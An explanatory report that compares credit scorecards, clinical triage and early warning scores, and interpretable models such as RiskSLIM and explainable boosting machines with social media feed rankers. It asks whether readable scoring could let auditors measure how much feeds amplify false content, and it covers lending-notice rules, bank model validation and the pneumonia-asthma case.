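# Can interpretable scoring models make news feed ranking auditable for false content?

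## What credit scores, triage scores and feed rankers compute

A scoring model turns facts about a case into a number that somebody acts on. Lenders use scoring models to decide who gets a loan, and hospitals use them to decide which patient needs a doctor first. Many of these models are simple enough that a person can read them line by line and see how each fact changed the total. Social media companies use much larger scoring models to order the posts in a user's feed. Since 2018 some researchers have proposed making feed rankers readable too, partly in the hope of curbing false news. The proposal succeeds in practice if an outside examiner can then tell whether a feed spreads false posts further than they would otherwise travel, and why.

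| | Credit score | Triage score | Feed ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One person's credit report | One patient's vital signs and symptoms | Thousands of signals about a user and the posts available to them |
| Output | One number | A total or an urgency category | An ordered list of posts |
| Who bears the result | The applicant | The patient, and others in the queue | The user, and everyone whose posts compete for a place |
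| What happens next | A lender approves or refuses, and sets terms | Staff decide how soon to act and who should come | The app displays the posts, and the user's reactions inform later predictions |

### Credit scores and triage scores

A credit score predicts how a person will handle credit, such as how likely they are to repay a loan on time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in *What is a credit score?*, lists the usual inputs: bill-paying history, unpaid debt, the number, type and age of loan accounts, the share of available credit in use, new applications, and any history of collections, foreclosure or bankruptcy. A formula turns these into a number, on most scales between 300 and 850. Lenders use it to decide whether to approve an application and to set the interest rate and credit limit. A person has several scores because the result depends on the formula, the data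 and the day it is calculated. But each score estimates one kind of outcome for one applicant, and if the lender makes the loan, it eventually learns whether the borrower paid.

Triage sorts patients by clinical urgency instead of arrival time. In the Manchester Triage System, which British emergency clinicians devised in the 1990s, a nurse picks one of 53 flowcharts to match the patient's complaint, such as chest pain, and works through a series of signs that determine the urgency category. The five categories range from red, with a target maximum wait of zero minutes, to blue, with 240 minutes. A nurse may override the category but must justify and document the change (Zaloznik Djordjevic, Fekonja and Strnad, 2026, *Manchester Triage System*).

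The National Early Warning Score, which hospitals across Britain's National Health Service use for adults, adds up points for six measurements: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature (Royal College of Physicians, 2017, *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2*). Each measurement scores more points the further it is from normal, and a patient who needs supplemental oxygen gets two more. A total of 1 to 4 leads to a nurse's assessment, 5 or 6 to an urgent review by a clinician, and 7 or more to an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. A single measurement that scores three points also leads to an urgent review, even if the total is below 5. The College describes the score as an aid to clinical judgement and wants clinicians to override it when they are worried about a patient.

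Urgency is harder to check than repayment. Zaloznik Djordjevic and colleagues found no universally accepted gold standard for whether the Manchester triage system works, so researchers use hospital admission, intensive care or death within a short period instead. An interpretable score may therefore still have a target that researchers can't observe directly.

### How a feed ranker orders posts

A feed ranker is more like a triage score than a credit score, because it reorders a queue that could otherwise be chronological. But each feed is ordered for one user at one moment, and the app displays it within seconds, without anyone to override the order as a nurse can in triage. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) explains Facebook's ranking process step by step, using an invented user named Juan.

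The system gathers more than a thousand posts, including everything that Juan's friends, groups and pages have shared since his last login and some older posts that he has not seen or that have since started a conversation among his friends. Integrity processes determine whether any post needs special treatment, and a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500. More powerful neural networks then predict how likely Juan is to like each post, comment on it or react in other ways. The system combines these predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. A final pass applies rules for variety, so that Juan does not get one video after another. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, gives the same outline and also puts the reduced pool at about 500 posts. X, formerly Twitter, describes a similar sequence for its For You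 feed, which draws on the accounts a user follows and a global pool of posts.

Two parts of this pipeline matter most to someone trying to read it. The prediction layer estimates how likely a user is to like, reply to, share or report a post. The weighting layer multiplies those estimates by chosen weights and adds them up. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, write Instagram's score for a candidate post *c* as a weighted sum:

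*s(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + …*

Each *p* is the prediction for one kind of engagement, and each *w* is its weight. A person can write down the weighted sum, but each *p* comes from a large learned model.

The weights matter because the predictions disagree. In Juan's case, he is more likely to like a friend's running video but more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way. Suppose the chances of a like are 0.30 for the video and 0.20 for the article, and the chances of a comment are 0.02 and 0.05. If both actions have a weight of 1, the video wins by 0.32 to 0.25. Raise the weight on comments to 5 and the article wins by 0.45 to 0.40. (The numbers are invented; real weights are a matter of what platforms disclose.)

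Lada and colleagues state the goal of ranking as long-term value for the user, rather than likes and comments. No log records that value, so the models learn from proxy labels, which are measurable quantities that stand in for it. Facebook also asks users in surveys whether a post was worth their time, and uses the answers in ranking. Meta says on another page about its ranking that it also predicts whether a post is problematic and should get less distribution, and that it uses this prediction in the final ordering. A suspicion that a post is false could lower its score this way, but only as one prediction among others.

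According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, and the core is typically a linear combination like Instagram's. But the full algorithm often has hundreds of additional terms, or adjusts the weights depending on context.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is one that a person can read directly to see how each input affects the output, without a second model to explain it. The early warning score is interpretable because a nurse can see how many points each reading added. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, and it may not match what the model did. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should stop relying on such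 explanations when the stakes are high and build interpretable models from the start.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes post-hoc explanations as approximations of a system's outputs with no formal connection to the original model, so they may not be faithful to it. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) cites a finding from credit scoring that explanations from two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, become less stable as one outcome becomes rarer than the other. Feeds mostly predict rare events. Chen and colleagues describe most of the rates at which individual Instagram users take a given action as tiny. This is a reason to expect unstable explanations for feeds too, but it is not evidence of them.

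*How Simple Can It Get?* also points out that rule lists, decision trees and additive models become harder to follow as they grow, so a ranker with hundreds of terms might not be interpretable in practice, even if each term is legible. *GFGE* (2026) formally defines both ideas as capacities for understanding. Neither guarantees that an account is faithful to the model or that it identifies a cause.

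### Audits, amplification and false content

In an audit, someone other than the team that runs a system checks whether it does what its operator claims or what a rule requires. Feed audits usually examine amplification, the extra exposure a ranking system gives a post compared with a stated baseline.

Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, had an unusually good baseline. When Twitter introduced its personalised feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a feed that simply listed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The measure compares the share of users in each group who encounter a given set of posts:

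*amplification = (share on the ranked feed ÷ share on the chronological feed − 1) × 100%*

If 3% of users on the ranked feed see the posts and 2% on the chronological feed do, amplification is 50%. Equal shares give 0%, and double the reach gives 100%. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because its users still see what people on the ranked feed have shared, and Huszár and colleagues expect this to make their figures too low. Their results also depend on the unit of analysis. They found differences between political parties when they pooled each party's posts, but no association with party when they compared individual politicians.

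Other auditors have used other baselines. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's For You feed with the chronological Following feed of the same account. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compares what left- or right-leaning test accounts saw with what politically balanced test accounts saw, so its ratio measures how exposure differs between kinds of user rather than what ranking adds to a chronological list. *Lecture II* (2024), a lecture on how platforms distribute attention, points out that every post on a platform is amplified relative to a private server. An amplification figure therefore means little without a stated baseline.

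The measurement also requires identifying false content, meaning posts with claims that checking has shown to be untrue. Checking is slow, so researchers often instead count posts that link to low-credibility sources, which are publishers that rating bodies judge unreliable. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), for example, relies on NewsGuard, whose trained journalists score news sites on nine criteria. These scores rate whole sites rather than the accuracy of individual articles, and they cannot cover posts that are only text.

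*CRED-1* (2026), a dataset of 2,672 web domains drawn from lists of unreliable sources, shows how wide the gap is between rating sources and checking claims. Only 67 of the domains, or 2.5%, had any fact-checked claim in Google's index. Studies that rely on source ratings count a true article from a listed site against a feed, and they leave out a false rumour posted without a link. The ratings are still useful because they allow measurement at a scale that fact-checkers cannot reach. However, an audit showing that a feed amplifies low-credibility sources does not establish that it amplifies false claims.

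### The proposal for interpretable feeds

Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms*, argued for interpretable feeds as a defence against fake news. They grouped existing defences by when each can act. Fact-checkers and detectors of forged images can work when a story first appears. Methods that analyse users' reactions or sharing patterns work only after people have seen it. Between these stages, a feed algorithm distributes the story, and Mohseni and Ragan found little research on defences at that point.

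They suggested showing users how the feed selects posts, perhaps by visualising the model's parameters, and letting them adjust it. They expected users who could see the filters on their feed to notice bias and be suspicious of odd results. They drew the parallel with lending themselves, citing work on how people judge explanations of loan and car insurance decisions. They thought a feed resembles such a decision because the user has little or no chance to choose among the alternatives.

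The paper reviews earlier work and makes an argument, but Mohseni and Ragan did not build a ranker or test their claims. Their boldest claim, that a layer of explanation would help eliminate the propagation of fake content, depends on users becoming more aware and then acting on that awareness. The closest evidence they cite is an experiment by Rader, Cotter and Cho, in which general explanations of Facebook's feed made users more aware of how it works. Greater awareness does not show that false stories would reach fewer people. *Open Issues in Combating Fake News* (2019) again presented interpretability as an opportunity and gave three examples of how feed algorithms are vulnerable to propagating fake news.

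Mohseni and Ragan also use the word "interpretable" differently from Rudin, whose paper appeared the same month. They call an algorithm interpretable if it generates explanations, and they write of adding a layer of explanation to a recommender. Rudin would class much of that as explaining a black box. Mohseni and Ragan also intend their explanations for users, who want to know about their own feeds, while an auditor has to establish what a ranker does to false posts across millions of feeds.

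### Four questions for an auditor

Anyone reading a patient's chart can see within seconds what produced the early warning score, because the points are on the chart. It is harder to explain why a user saw a particular post. The feed's weighting layer can show that a high predicted chance of a comment put the post near the top, but not why the prediction was high. Among the signals behind one Facebook prediction, Meta lists "an embedding to represent the viewer", which is a learned list of numbers that individually mean little to a human reader. Chen and colleagues report that Instagram's like prediction has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking, so a good part of the explanation may be the viewer's habits rather than the post. The post's position also depends on the several hundred posts it competes with, whereas an applicant's credit score does not change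 when someone else applies.

*PILOT* (2025), an experimental tool that lets people write rules for their own feeds, suggests what a full explanation of a ranking would require. It records a trace for every candidate post as it ranks them, so nobody has to reconstruct an explanation later. It can do this because it orders posts with filters and a simple sorting method, although some of the topic tags it filters on are inferred.

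A ranking rule could favour false content without containing any term for truth. In *Feed Ranking and Social Harms*, a set of slides for the Integrity Institute, a group of technology workers, Shiffman quotes Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg on the company's own research. According to Zuckerberg, people engage more with content the closer it comes to what the platform prohibits, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. If false posts attract more comments, then a weight on comments raises their ranking. An auditor can read that weight but cannot tell from it whether false posts attract more comments. Finding out requires labelled posts, and Shiffman suggests comparing the share of harmful content at different levels of predicted engagement.

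Anyone with the stored predictions can re-sort yesterday's posts under new weights, as with the running video and the Milky Way article. The new order doesn't show how people's behaviour would change, since they would then share and comment on different posts. Meta's engineers have the formula and everything behind it, but they still test every new term in a live randomised experiment. Chen and colleagues add that the company tunes the weights jointly, so one new term disturbs the balance among all the others.

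An auditor needs to know whether the live system matches its published description. The Royal College of Physicians released its score in 2012, revised it in 2017, and requires digital versions to keep the scoring and alert thresholds unchanged. Meta, by contrast, warns that its models and signals "change frequently", and Instagram can add a term to its formula with a configuration change that ships in hours and can be reverted as quickly. The formula that Chen and colleagues published is also simplified, because the deployed version multiplies some groups of terms together. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) observes that earlier outside studies of amplification measured what feeds delivered but did not explore their internal components. To check a formula against its results, an auditor would need the formula and the feed it produced on the same day.

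## How interpretable scoring models are built and read

A nurse can read the early warning score because its builders kept it to a short sum. Credit scorecards, seizure scores and the curve-based models that statisticians favour work in much the same way, by adding up a separate contribution from each input. The models differ in where the contributions come from and how much detail each contribution can hold.

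### From past loans to a scorecard

A lender builds a scorecard from loans whose outcomes it already knows. For example, a hypothetical lender has 9,000 finished loans, of which borrowers repaid 8,000 and defaulted on 1,000. It has four facts about each loan from the time of application.

The analyst first cuts each input into ranges, or bins, and computes a weight of evidence for every bin:

*WoE = ln(share of all repaid loans in the bin ÷ share of all defaulted loans in the bin)*

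Borrowers who were using more than 70% of their available credit took out 10% of the repaid loans and 40% of the defaulted ones. Their weight of evidence is ln(0.10 ÷ 0.40), or −1.39. A bin with equal shares gets zero, because the lender learns nothing about repayment from it.

Next comes a logistic regression, which estimates the odds of repayment from the four weights of evidence:

*ln(odds of repayment) = a + b₁WoE₁ + b₂WoE₂ + b₃WoE₃ + b₄WoE₄*

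If the inputs were unrelated, every coefficient *b* would be close to 1. But people who miss payments also tend to be near their credit limits, and the regression usually shrinks the coefficients so that the score does not count the same risk twice. Suppose the coefficients are 0.9 for missed payments, 0.8 for credit in use, 0.5 for account age and 0.6 for new applications, and *a* is 2.08, which corresponds to odds of 8 to 1.

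Few people think in log-odds, so the lender converts them to points. It picks two conventions: a score of 600 means odds of 32 to 1, and every 20 points doubles the odds. That fixes the conversion:

*score = 500 + (20 ÷ ln 2) × ln(odds of repayment)*

Everyone starts from 560, the score for odds of 8 to 1. Heavy use of credit contributes 0.8 × −1.39 × 28.85, or −32 points. The other entries on the card are calculated the same way.

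| Input | Range | Repaid loans | Defaulted loans | WoE | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, past two years | None | 80% | 40% | 0.69 | +18 |
| | One | 10% | 20% | −0.69 | −18 |
| | Two or more | 10% | 40% | −1.39 | −36 |
| Share of available credit in use | Under 30% | 60% | 30% | 0.69 | +16 |
| | 30% to 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| | Over 70% | 10% | 40% | −1.39 | −32 |
| Age of oldest account | Over 10 years | 40% | 20% | 0.69 | +10 |
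| | 3 to 10 years | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 3 years | 20% | 40% | −0.69 | −10 |
| New credit applications, past six months | None | 50% | 25% | 0.69 | +12 |
| | One or two | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| | Three or more | 25% | 50% | −0.69 | −12 |

Suppose Nadia applies for a loan. She has missed one payment, uses half of her available credit, opened her oldest account 12 years ago and has applied for credit four times in the past six months. Her score is 560 − 18 + 0 + 10 − 12 = 540, which means odds of 4 to 1 that she will repay, or a 20% chance of default. The lender refuses her because its cut-off is 560.

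Anyone holding the card can work out what would have changed the decision. Without the missed payment, Nadia would have scored 576 and passed. With two recent applications instead of four, she would have scored 552 and still failed. These calculations show how her score would change, but the card provides no evidence that making two fewer applications would make her more likely to repay.

### Turning lost points into reasons

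Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to tell Nadia the principal reasons it refused her. The official commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* describes two acceptable ways to pick them from a credit score. The lender can compare her points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or with the average among all applicants. Either way, the reasons are the factors on which she fell furthest below the average.

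Suppose the lender has both sets of averages on file:

| Input | Nadia's points | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −18 | 2 | 20 | 7 | 25 |
| New applications | −12 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 14 |
| Credit in use | 0 | −2 | None | 5 | 5 |
| Age of oldest account | +10 | 3 | None | 2 | None |

In both comparisons, the missed payment ranks first and the new applications second. Only the comparison with all applicants adds a minor third reason, the share of credit in use. So even with a completely readable model, a lender has to choose a comparison group before it can name reasons, much as a feed auditor has to choose a baseline before measuring amplification.

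### Points for patients

Clinicians largely settled the points in the early warning score by judgement and then tested the score on patient records. Here is an invented patient, scored with the 2017 version of the table:

| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 per minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Supplemental oxygen | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 |
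| Pulse | 112 per minute | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.6 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

A total of 7 calls for an emergency assessment. With a pulse of 110, the patient would have scored 6 and been due an urgent review instead, because a pulse of 110 adds one point and a pulse of 111 adds two. In any score built from ranges, a small change in a measurement can change the result this way, but these points are easy to find because the table lists every boundary.

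Researchers can also learn the points from data. The obvious way is to fit a logistic regression and round the coefficients to whole numbers, but rounding does uneven damage: coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0 and 1, which wipes out one input and inflates the other. Ustun and Rudin built a method called RiskSLIM that searches for the best whole-number points directly. It minimises

*average logistic loss + C₀ × (number of inputs with non-zero points)*

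subject to the rule that every entry is a whole number in a small range, such as −5 to 5. The logistic loss is a penalty that grows as the predicted risks depart from what happened to the patients. The second term charges a fixed price, *C₀*, for each input in the score, so an input stays only if it improves the fit by more than that price. The analyst can add further rules, for instance that the score may use at most five inputs or that a certain symptom may never lower the risk. The search is slow when there are many candidate inputs, but the software reports how far its answer could be from the best possible one, which rounding cannot do.

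Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) used this method on more than 5,000 sessions of EEG monitoring, which records the brain's electrical activity, to predict seizures in hospital patients. The result is 2HELPS2B, whose name is also its contents. A patient gets one point for each of five findings: a repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz (2H), isolated epileptic discharges (E), certain patterns on one side of the brain or independently on both (L), extra fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern (P), and an earlier seizure (S). Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges (B) are worth two. The total converts to a risk by a formula short enough to memorise:

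*risk of seizure = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − score))*

A score of 0 means a risk of about 5%, 1 means 12%, 2 means 27%, 3 means 50% and 4 means 73%. A patient with isolated discharges and an earlier seizure scores 2, and a doctor can check that sum at the bedside.

AutoScore, which Xie and colleagues published in 2020, is a more practical way to build clinical scoring models. It first uses a random forest, a black box made of many decision trees, to rank the candidate inputs by how useful they are. The forest influences which inputs are selected but isn't used to score patients. The software then cuts the top inputs into ranges, fits a logistic regression, divides the coefficients by the smallest one and rounds the results. It plots accuracy against the number of inputs, and the analyst picks the point where adding more barely improves accuracy. Finally, a clinician can move the range boundaries to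 familiar values, such as an age of 60 instead of 58.7.

The same group used AutoScore on more than 200,000 emergency admissions at a hospital in Singapore to produce three versions of the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP), which estimate the risk of death within 2, 7 and 30 days. A points table applies only to the outcome its builders chose, and each time horizon needs its own table because the signs that best predict death within 2 days differ slightly from those that best predict death within 30 days.

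### Curves instead of points

The credit scorecard treats a borrower who uses 31% of her credit exactly like one who uses 69%. A generalized additive model (GAM), a form that Hastie and Tibshirani developed in the 1980s, replaces the few coarse steps with a curve for each input:

*g(E[y]) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)*

Here *E[y]* is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is a probability. The function *g* converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added, usually the log-odds for probabilities. Each *f* is a curve that depends on only one input, and most versions also add a constant. A scorecard also fits this formula, with each curve a step function of two or three steps.

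The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which researchers at Microsoft developed, is a modern way to fit the curves. Training goes round and round the inputs:

1. The algorithm starts with the average outcome as its prediction for everyone.
2. It takes the first input and fits a tiny decision tree, using that input alone, to the errors that remain. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the prediction.
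3. It moves to the next input and does the same, and so on through all of them, for thousands of rounds.
4. At the end it adds together all the tiny trees that used the same input. Since each of them depended on one input, their sum is a single curve, which the software stores as a lookup table.

The small steps matter when inputs overlap. If training fitted the curve for missed payments first, in one large step, that curve would absorb all the signal that missed payments share with heavy credit use, and the curve for credit use would look misleadingly flat. Alternating between the two in small steps spreads the shared signal over both curves. This makes them steadier, but it also means an auditor can't take the height of one curve as that input's whole influence on repayment.

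Some effects depend on two inputs together, so separate curves can't capture them. Heavy use of credit may be a worse sign in someone who opened a first account last year than in someone with a 20-year history. An EBM can therefore add pairwise terms, *fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)*, each of which an auditor can view as a heat map. Ten inputs have 45 possible pairs and 23 inputs have 253, so the software ranks the pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps only a few, though each one it keeps makes the model harder to read as a whole.

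An auditor reads a curve by checking where it crosses zero, where it jumps, and how many cases fall in each part of its range. Suppose the curve for credit use falls steadily until 90% and then rises, so that people close to their limit look like better risks than people slightly further from it. There may have been very few such borrowers, or the lender may have already phoned them about their debts. The curve doesn't show the cause, so someone who knows the lending business has to decide what the rise means.

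If the rise in the curve is an artefact, the auditor can change it by overwriting some numbers in the lookup table, without retraining the model or altering the other curves. But overlapping inputs limit what an edit can do. If the auditor deletes a suspect input and retrains the model, part of that input's effect may move into the curves of related inputs.

### Forcing a curve to run one way

A model's builder can set a monotonic constraint in advance, so that a curve may only rise or only fall. For example, more missed payments can never raise a credit score. Scorecard builders enforce this by merging neighbouring ranges until the weights of evidence are in increasing or decreasing order. RiskSLIM and EBMs can apply the constraint during training.

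Modelers can also repair a curve after training by averaging the stretches that are out of order. Suppose 300 past borrowers used 80% to 90% of their credit and the curve gives them −1.10 in log-odds of repayment, while 100 used more than 90% and get −0.90. The predicted chance of repayment should not rise with credit use, so both stretches get their weighted average, (300 × −1.10 + 100 × −0.90) ÷ 400 = −1.05. Repair after training avoids one problem with constraints applied during training, which can push the forbidden pattern into the curves of overlapping inputs, where no one is checking for it.

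Without a monotonicity constraint, a lending model could take points from an applicant for having too few missed payments, and the lender would then have to send her a letter giving that as a reason. Even with the constraint, the builder must check any pairwise terms, shown as heat maps, because they can reverse the direction of a curve for some applicants.

### A model in two layers

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, ran a competition for explaining credit models. It supplied data on about 10,000 people who had applied for a line of credit against their home, with 23 inputs each, to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The organisers expected teams to train a black box and then explain it. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), by Chaofan Chen, Rudin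 and colleagues, describes an entry that needed no separate explanation.

Twenty-three curves are a lot to take in at once, so the team sorted the inputs into ten groups, such as delinquency, recent inquiries and use of credit. Each group gets a small additive model of its own:

*rₖ = σ(aₖ + sum of the step functions for the inputs in group k)*

The function *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so *rₖ* works as a risk score for that group alone. A second layer combines the ten:

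*probability of default = σ(b₀ + b₁r₁ + … + b₁₀r₁₀)*

The builders imposed monotonic constraints on the steps where they knew the direction of the effect. A loan officer can read the model from the top down, first seeing which of the ten group scores contributed most to the total, then which inputs drove those scores. Because the model squeezes each group score into a limited range, one late payment changes the delinquency score less if that score is already near its maximum. An input's effect therefore depends on the other inputs in its group, so the model is not quite a GAM. The cases from lending and medicine compare the accuracy of such models with that of black boxes.

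A feed ranker's prediction and weighting layers only partly resemble the two layers of the lending model. A person can read both layers of the lending model, and all ten of its group scores are about one borrower's default.

### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

Readable scoring models are useful in American lending because lenders must be able to explain why they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The CFPB says a lender may not simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score".

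Under the commentary, each reason must describe a factor the system actually scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant might not see how it relates to credit. The CFPB gives the age of a car as an example. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If the lender uses both a scoring system and a human underwriter, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both if her score was borderline and a person then refused her.

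The requirement does not oblige a lender to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender also does not have to publish the points or the cut-off. Nadia's letter might read "missed payments; number of recent applications", and she could not reconstruct her score of 540 from it.

Both of the CFPB's methods for choosing reasons assume that each factor has its own points. A scorecard already has them, and an EBM's curves give them directly. A lender using a neural network must first produce them with a post-hoc method and then be confident that they "accurately describe" what the network did. Regulation B does not forbid black boxes, but an additive model can meet its requirement for accurate reasons with little extra work.

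In 2022 the CFPB told lenders in a circular that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them against picking the closest item on the sample form when that item did not match the real reason. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents in its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the text of the regulation that the circulars interpreted.

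A larger change took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a summary by Congress's audit office, a new rule amended the parts of Regulation B on disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The summary does not list notices to refused applicants among the changes, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still has the same two methods for choosing reasons.

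Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than others without intent to discriminate and without a legitimate business need. The CFPB will no longer use statistical analyses that detect disparate impact when it enforces the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued on 29 October 2026 to stop the changes. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents both organisations.

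Federal rules thus still require lenders to explain each refusal, but the CFPB has given up a tool for finding patterns across refusals. Individual letters can't replace that tool, because each one describes only the points that one applicant lost. Even if every letter were accurate, a lender using the scorecard could still refuse one group far more often than another. A feed auditor also needs to see the pattern across cases.

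### How banks check their models

Refused applicants see only the reasons for their own refusal. The bank's validators and government examiners check whether the whole scorecard works. The validators are supposed to be independent of the people who built it. From 2011, the main American guidance on these checks was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

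The new guidance divides validation into three parts. To check the conceptual soundness of Nadia's scorecard, a validator reviews why the builders chose these four inputs and a boundary at 70%, and what data they used. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. About 20% of borrowers who score 540 should default, and if 35% do, the card needs work. (The bank would have to lend to some people below its cut-off to find out.) Ongoing monitoring checks whether the card still holds as products, customers and the economy change. The guidance calls for "effective challenge" throughout, which means criticism by experts with the competence, independence and standing in the organisation to get a model changed.

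A bank's model can pass validation without being readable. For some models, the Federal Reserve considers interpretability measures or comparison with other models more practical than a review of the theory. Banks that buy a model may never see its code or data, but the guidance still expects them to understand its design and test its results. Outcomes analysis is possible without seeing inside the model, but a readable model lets a validator find a bad boundary before it leads to bad loans.

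The 2026 text has little force, however. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets and contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it. Examiners can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that stem from poor control of models. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also announced that it was rescinding its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The OCC said in the same bulletin that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on how banks use AI.

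The April guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. The OCC addressed them on 4 November 2026 in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners named after the government's new term for artificial intelligence. It covers credit decisions, among other uses. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure would have worse consequences, however sophisticated the system is, and lists documentation, auditability and independent challenge among sixteen components. For ordinary scoring models, it refers examiners back to the April principles. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. The April guidance does not bind banks either.

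### The conditions behind a readable score

All these methods depend on a small number of inputs that have meaning outside the model. Nadia's card has four inputs and twelve ranges, and she knows what a missed payment is. A monotonic constraint also requires meaningful inputs, because someone has to know whether the prediction should rise or fall as the input increases. Nobody knows this for the 37th position of an embedding. A builder could still plot the curve for that position, but an auditor would have no grounds for calling any shape wrong.

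The model must also stay unchanged long enough to be tested. A lender that defines default over two years waits two years to learn whether its scorecard was right, and the result applies to the version it used at the time. The average points behind Nadia's reasons also come from a particular version. Lenders do replace their scorecards, but until they do, they score thousands of cases with the same table, which a validator can test against those cases.

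A scoring model also needs one outcome that somebody later observes. Weight of evidence cannot be computed until every past loan is marked as repaid or defaulted, and 20 points on the card mean a doubling of the odds of that event only. Even lending and medicine meet this condition imperfectly. A lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. A hospital treats the patients who score highest, and if the treatment works, its records make a high score look less dangerous than it was. With two outcomes, the builder would need two cards, just as SERP needed three. To merge them into one number, somebody would have to decide how much each outcome matters relative to the other, which cannot be worked out from records of past cases.

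Finally, a credit or medical score is about an identified person, which makes errors easier to catch. The lender knows where to send Nadia's letter, and she is well placed to notice if the missed payment on her file belongs to someone else. A nurse who doubts a pulse reading of 112 can take it again. A false post ranked high in a million feeds has no single applicant or patient. Its author may be pleased with the ranking, and the readers who believed the post do not know there is anything to dispute.

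## What readable scores have let people catch in lending and medicine

Nadia can't spot a fault in the scorecard itself, and such a fault affects everyone it scores. The best-documented faults of that kind come from medicine. People found some by reading the model and others only by comparing its scores with what happened to patients.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the project decided not to use them on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces that decision to another program the project was testing, which learned readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die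 than other patients.

The rule matched the records because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that had kept their death rate low.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and the team knew several ways to remove it. But they worried that they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

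On one of the project's two datasets, this choice meant much worse predictions. The neural network had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86, and logistic regression had 0.77. Here, AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the other dataset, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a GAM with a few pairwise terms. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but they could delete its curve or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They also saw that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s team had not noticed. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted someone to investigate before anyone edited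 those curves.

Other curves revealed oddities in the records. The heart rate curve was flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute, and the data turned out to contain no patients in that range. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered normal heart rates as zero. The age curve jumped at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues thought retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in insurance and activity, but they could not say whether the second was real.

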